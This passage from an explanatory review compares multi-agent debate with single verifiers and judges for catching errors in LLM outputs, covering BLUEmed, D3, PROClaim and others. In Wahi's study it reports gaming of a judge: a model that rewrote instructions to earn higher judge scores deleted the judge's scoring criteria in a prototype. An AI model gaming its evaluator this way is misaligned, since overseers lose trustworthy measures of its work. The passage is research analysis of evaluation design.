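| Answer accuracy | Voting | *L-MAD* | No | 6 to 8 points higher with two models, 1 to 5 lower with two |
| Task success | Central coordinator | Google and MIT | Reasoning tokens, by the paper's account | 1 point higher |
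| Error detection | One verdict | Scale | Roughly | 59 points more errors caught, 29 points more false alarms on average |
| Error detection | Voting | Chen and colleagues | Total tokens | Higher F2 score for collaborative debate |
| Error detection | Agent with a separate verifier | None | | |

At matched budgets, debate has mostly tied with or lost to simpler methods at producing right answers. In the only matched-budget comparison on error detection, by Chen and colleagues, debate did better, though the models were older and the score rewards frequent flagging. These results are compatible because voting works well when many samples contain the right answer, while detecting an error may depend on one agent noticing a clause that the others overlooked.

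None of these studies counts both misses and false alarms while comparing debate with a single agent that has a separate verifier at the same budget. In such a test, both designs would check the same outputs, and the experimenters would count every token used to produce candidates as well as to check them. Counting both matters because producing candidates can use far more tokens than checking them, as in VeriHarness, where the ten runs per task used far more than choosing among their outputs.

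For long documents such as contract summaries, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate, at equal tokens, with one model that reads several independent outputs and picks or combines the best. Voting would not work as a control because no two summaries are identical. The debaters would also need the same tools and sources as the verifier. If only the verifier could open the contract, the experiment would measure the value of reading the contract.

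## Designs that combine opposing arguments with a verifier

Developers can combine debate with a verifier, much as real courts mix the two procedures. Advocates can argue before a program checks their claims, a neutral agent can gather the facts before anyone argues, or the system can hold a debate only when a check that uses less compute is inconclusive.

### Collecting the facts before the arguments

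One reason to add an opponent is that a judge model working alone may score outputs too highly. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports this from months of running systems in which one model rewrites instructions to earn higher scores from a judge model. One such judge rated code from 1 to 5. It gave 4 for robustness to a service that would eventually crash because it kept allocating memory without releasing it, while a human expert gave 1. It gave 4 overall to an interface component that never closed its event subscriptions, while the expert gave 2. It also gave 4 to a program that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and its output praised the error handling as defensive.

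Three hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens, but an accident in an early prototype gives broader evidence. The rewriting model deleted the judge's scoring criteria, the judge stopped returning usable scores, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. Measured against the human scores, the constant 3 had an average error of 0.92 points, slightly less than the 0.96 for the judge's own ratings, many of which were 4s and 5s.

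Judges also wrongly failed agents. In a contract review, a judge failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, because the agent had not flagged a stray semicolon.

Wahi first tried to correct the code judge by rewriting its instructions. After four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps, exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score, rather than after, raised agreement to 51.9%. On 54 code directories, that is five more exact matches than in the previous round and three more than at the start. Human experts provided the reference scores for only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores provided the rest.

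Wahi then proposes splitting the judge into four roles. An examiner lists facts, such as which resources the code acquires and whether it releases them, and may not comment on quality. An advocate argues for the highest score the record supports, and a challenger argues the opposite case. If the challenger finds a serious memory leak, the robustness and overall scores cannot exceed 2. An adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the record and gives its reasons before its scores.

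In the contract example, the examiner would list every date and amount in the summary beside the clause it comes from, so the challenger would see the mismatch at once. But if the examiner left clause 9 out of the record, the challenger would have no evidence to cite.

Wahi has not run the four-role design. Wahi expects the score caps to help because they constrain the judge instead of advising it, but two of the four failed rounds had added caps to the single judge's instructions, so the caps have less support than the proposal suggests. A program could apply the caps after the adjudicator confirms a finding, so that applying them does not depend on a model.

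The system that Wahi did run gives measured results priority over a model's opinion. A model reviews each proposed change to an agent's instructions, but a failed program check blocks the change even if the reviewer approves it. The system also undoes any change that lowers the agent's pass rate. The reviewer, which only read the changes, approved six that had passed the first checks but made the results worse when the system ran them. One of them cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

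### Separate sources and fixed rules

*BLUEmed* combines debate, retrieved evidence and fixed rules to find clinical notes that contain a plausible but wrong medical term. Two expert models read each note, one with passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other with passages from WebMD. Using separate sources makes them less likely to share a retrieval error. If they agree on the verdict, the wrong term, and its replacement, they skip the rebuttals. A judge then reads their arguments and passages from both sites.

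After the judge's verdict, a program applies fixed rules. The main rule clears a flagged note unless at least one expert named both a wrong term and the correct one. If both experts flag the note and each supplies such a pair, the note stays flagged even if the judge disagrees. The paper also lists five medical rules, but as described they would never change a verdict, because they apply only to notes that the main rule has already cleared.

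The test set has 597 notes, of which 311 contain an error. The reported percentages for GPT-4o, without worked examples in the prompt, correspond to these counts:

| Check | Errors caught, of 311 | False alarms, of 286 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with Mayo Clinic passages | 181 | 117 | 58.6% |
| One agent with WebMD passages | 193 | 134 | 57.8% |
| Debate without retrieval | 270 | 226 | 55.3% |
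| BLUEmed | 193 | 75 | 67.7% |

BLUEmed caught the same number of errors as the single agent with WebMD passages. Its accuracy was 10 points higher only because it raised 59 fewer false alarms. Debate without retrieval caught the most errors, but it flagged 83% of all notes, and flagging every note would have given 52.1% accuracy.

With worked examples in the prompt, BLUEmed reached its best accuracy, 69.1%, catching about 199 errors with about 72 false alarms. The single agents flagged much less than they had without examples. One caught 87 errors with 31 false alarms and the other caught 93 with 27, so BLUEmed caught more than twice as many errors as either.

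The paper credits retrieval with making the debate more precise, which may be right, but the researchers never tested the fixed rules separately. A rule that mostly clears flagged notes would also reduce both false alarms and caught errors, which is the pattern in the table. Nor did they compare BLUEmed, which makes four to six model calls per note at about $0.04, with several single-agent checks at the same cost. The choice of model also matters, since accuracy without worked examples fell to 59.6% with the newer GPT-5.2 in every role.

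A similar rule for the contract summary could ignore any attack that does not quote both the "30 days" in the summary and the 60 days in clause 9. But the rule would also pass a summary that left out the notice period, because there would be no wrong figure to quote.

### A jury and a rule for stopping

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) adds a jury to a debate scored by a judge. Each advocate defends one of two answers to a question, and the judge scores their arguments. Five jurors with personas, such as a retired ethics professor or a business owner, then read the anonymized transcript and vote. In one version, three advocates per answer each write a single defense. In the other, one advocate per answer argues for up to five rounds.

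On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the one-round version picked the human-preferred answer 85.1% of the time and the longer version 86.3%, compared with 72.5% for a single judge. GPT-4-Turbo filled every role. Because people may prefer an answer that contains an error, these figures don't show how many errors each setup missed.

The experiment on separate parts credits the jury with most of the gain:

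| Version | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% |

The score in the first row is the same as the single judge's, so either the advocates added nothing when one juror decided, or that row is the single judge without a debate. Either way, the table gives no evidence that the advocates helped. The personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks but only 0.5 on objective ones such as coding, mathematics and factual questions, which are closer to error checking.

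The reported gain from voting also seems too large given how often jurors agreed. Pairs of jurors agreed on 89.5% of verdicts. Voting helps most when exactly three of five jurors are right, and in those cases six of the ten pairs disagree. Because pairs disagree only 10.5% of the time overall, such splits can make up at most 17.5% of cases. The majority beats the average juror by 40 points in those cases, so voting can add at most 7 points overall. Starting from 74.8%, that gives at most 81.8%, below the reported 85.1%. The published figures are therefore inconsistent, possibly because they come from different samples.

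D3 reduces token use by stopping a debate when the gap between the two sides' scores settles or the budget runs out. In the longer version, 58% of debates stopped by round two, and stopping early used 40% fewer tokens than always running five rounds. Continuing would have changed 6% of the verdicts. Harrasse and colleagues report 92% accuracy for this test but 86.3% in their main results, so the effect of early stopping on accuracy is unclear. The gap can also settle when the judge's scores rest on an advocate's misleading argument, so a settled gap doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

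### Searching for evidence during the debate

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system that checks claims about COVID-19 against abstracts of medical papers. One model argues as plaintiff's counsel that the claim is true, and another argues for the defense that it is false. Unlike the advocates in D3, which argue from what they already have, these models can search for more evidence.

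In every round, each side identifies a gap in the evidence and proposes a search. A court model refines the query, and the system admits only results that differ enough from the evidence it already has. After the debate, the two debating models swap sides and argue the case again. Three different judge models then read both transcripts and vote.

These are the results on 120 claims, with the effect of removing one part at a time:

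| System | Claims judged correctly | Accuracy | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROClaim | 98 | 81.7% | 211,000 |
| Without the evidence search | 89 | 74.2% | 189,000 |
| Without swapping sides | 93 | 77.5% | 147,000 |
| With one judge instead of three | 94 | 78.3% | 196,000 |
| Without self-criticism after each round | 97 | 80.8% | 247,000 |
| Ordinary debate | 86 | 71.7% | 19,000 |
| One GPT-5-mini call with retrieval | 103 | 85.8% | not reported |

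The evidence search made the largest difference, though it amounts to nine claims. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Three runs of the full system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, so repeating the same procedure changed the result by more than removing any part did. (The 81.7% in the table comes from a majority vote over the three runs.)

A single call to GPT-5-mini, which is close to a simple verifier with sources, judged five more claims correctly than PROClaim. PROClaim uses that model as plaintiff's counsel, which must argue that every claim is true, and leaves the verdict to others. Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call leaves no record of a contested argument for people to inspect. Such a record may have some value, but PROClaim used 11 times as many tokens as ordinary debate to produce it.

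When the researchers removed the evidence search, the judges agreed with one another more often but were right less often. With less evidence to read, they may have made the same mistakes.

PROClaim's judges tended to refute claims too often, the opposite of the leniency in Wahi's code reviews. The scoring partly offsets this by counting an inconclusive verdict as support for the claim, because it treats a claim as standing until someone refutes it. A system built to catch errors would need to count inconclusive verdicts as refutations when missed errors do serious harm, because otherwise an inconclusive verdict on a false claim becomes a missed error.

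### Having the right answer and recognizing it

In all these systems, someone first has to come up with the right answer, and the final step then has to recognize it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measure these separately and call them proposal supply and readout. They made groups of four agents by slightly altering the weights of one small model, and chose agents that tended to get different questions right. The study measures final-answer accuracy. In one test, agents based on Qwen3-4B answered 300 general knowledge questions:

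| Stage | At least one agent right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 84.0% | 72.3% |
| After three rounds | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| After five rounds | 76.3% | 76.3% |

Before the debate, the group voted for a wrong answer on 35 questions (11.7%) even though at least one agent had the right one. After five rounds, the group answered 12 more questions correctly. However, the number of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell by 23, because agents who had it gave it up. By the end, the group voted for the right answer whenever any agent still had it.

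The same accounting gives a formula for debate's gain over the first vote:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions where at least one agent has the right answer but the first vote doesn't select it, and R is the share of those that debate corrects. N is the share of questions where no agent has the right answer, and I is the share of those where debate produces it anyway. V is the share of questions where the first vote is right, and L is the share of those where debate changes the answer to a wrong one.

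In this test, H was 11.7%, N was 16% and V was 72.3%, and the gain was 4 points. Assuming debate produced no right answers that nobody had at the start, it recovered 34% of the missed right answers (H) if it spoiled none of the answers that were already right (V). If it spoiled 3% of the answers in V, it recovered 53% of those in H.

This is another reason to record the agents' answers before they start discussing. A perfect verifier could reach 84.0% from the first answers but only 76.3% from the last ones. With agents based on OLMo3-7B, the figures were 70.0% and 59.3%.

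Zhao and colleagues tested recognition separately by keeping the candidate answers fixed. They took 200 cases in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, and gave one agent three short messages supporting the right one. Its accuracy averaged 65.5%, compared with 32.5% after neutral messages. Most of the gain came from OLMo3-7B, which improved by 56 and 58 percentage points on two sets of questions, while Qwen3-4B improved by 14 and 4.

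This shows that messages can change an agent's answer, but an agent that accepted every message would improve just as much when all the messages were right. A better test used right and wrong explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed so that agents could not copy them. For both models and both sets of questions, agents favored the right answer more after reading the right explanation than after reading the wrong one. The agents could therefore tell good reasoning from bad to some extent.

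The discussion also improved accuracy. When the researchers took a vote on the first answers and used a judge only to break ties, accuracy averaged 76.5% across several tests. After three rounds of discussion, the same procedure gave 78.5%. Because the judge acted only on ties, the comparison doesn't show whether a verifier that examined every first answer would have done as well without the discussion.

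### Debating only the doubtful outputs

A developer can reduce the compute used for debate by debating only the outputs for which a verifier's confidence in its verdict is low. Suppose checking an output takes 1 unit of compute, debating it takes 10, and confidence is low for 15% of outputs. For 1,000 outputs, checking would take 1,000 units and debating the 150 low-confidence ones would take 1,500, for a total of 2,500. Debating all 1,000 would take 10,000.

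If the verifier is unsure about a share u of the outputs, the rule uses an average of 1 + 10u units per output. With these figures, that is fewer than debating everything as long as u is below 90%. The second stage could also be a single critique instead of a debate, since one critique gives most of the benefit when the judge can see the whole output. At 3 units per critique, the total would fall to 1,450 units.

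The weakness of the rule is that errors the verifier confidently accepts never reach the debate. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and the verifier sorts them like this (also invented):

| | Confidently accepted | Unsure | Confidently rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 50 | 120 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 660 | 100 | 40 | 800 |
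| Total | 690 | 150 | 160 | 1,000 |

If the debate catches 80% of the wrong outputs it receives and rejects 10% of the correct ones, the whole system misses 40 errors and raises 50 false alarms. Debating every output at the same rates would also miss 40 errors, but it would raise 80 false alarms and cost four times as much. The rates may differ between the two designs, though, because outputs that are hard for a verifier to judge are probably harder for debaters too.

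Even a perfect debate would not catch the 30 errors that the verifier confidently accepted. Once the debate is reasonably good, the developer gains more by improving the verifier or the rule that decides which outputs go to debate.

The developer can debate a random sample of the confidently accepted outputs. A 5% sample adds about 35 debates, or 350 units, and contains only one or two of the 30 errors on average. Debating the sample therefore catches very few errors, but over many batches it lets the developer estimate how many get through.

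Another option is to add a second verifier from a different developer and debate every output on which the two disagree, as BLUEmed does when its experts disagree. This uses at least another 1,000 units in the example, and the benefit is limited because the verifiers' errors are correlated, so some errors will get past both without triggering a debate.

The developer could also always send deadlines, sums of money and passwords to a second check, whatever the verifier's confidence. The judge that praised code for silently discarding errors had looked at the faulty part and misunderstood it. Such a judge may well report full confidence, so a rule that triggers a second check only when confidence is low would let the code through.
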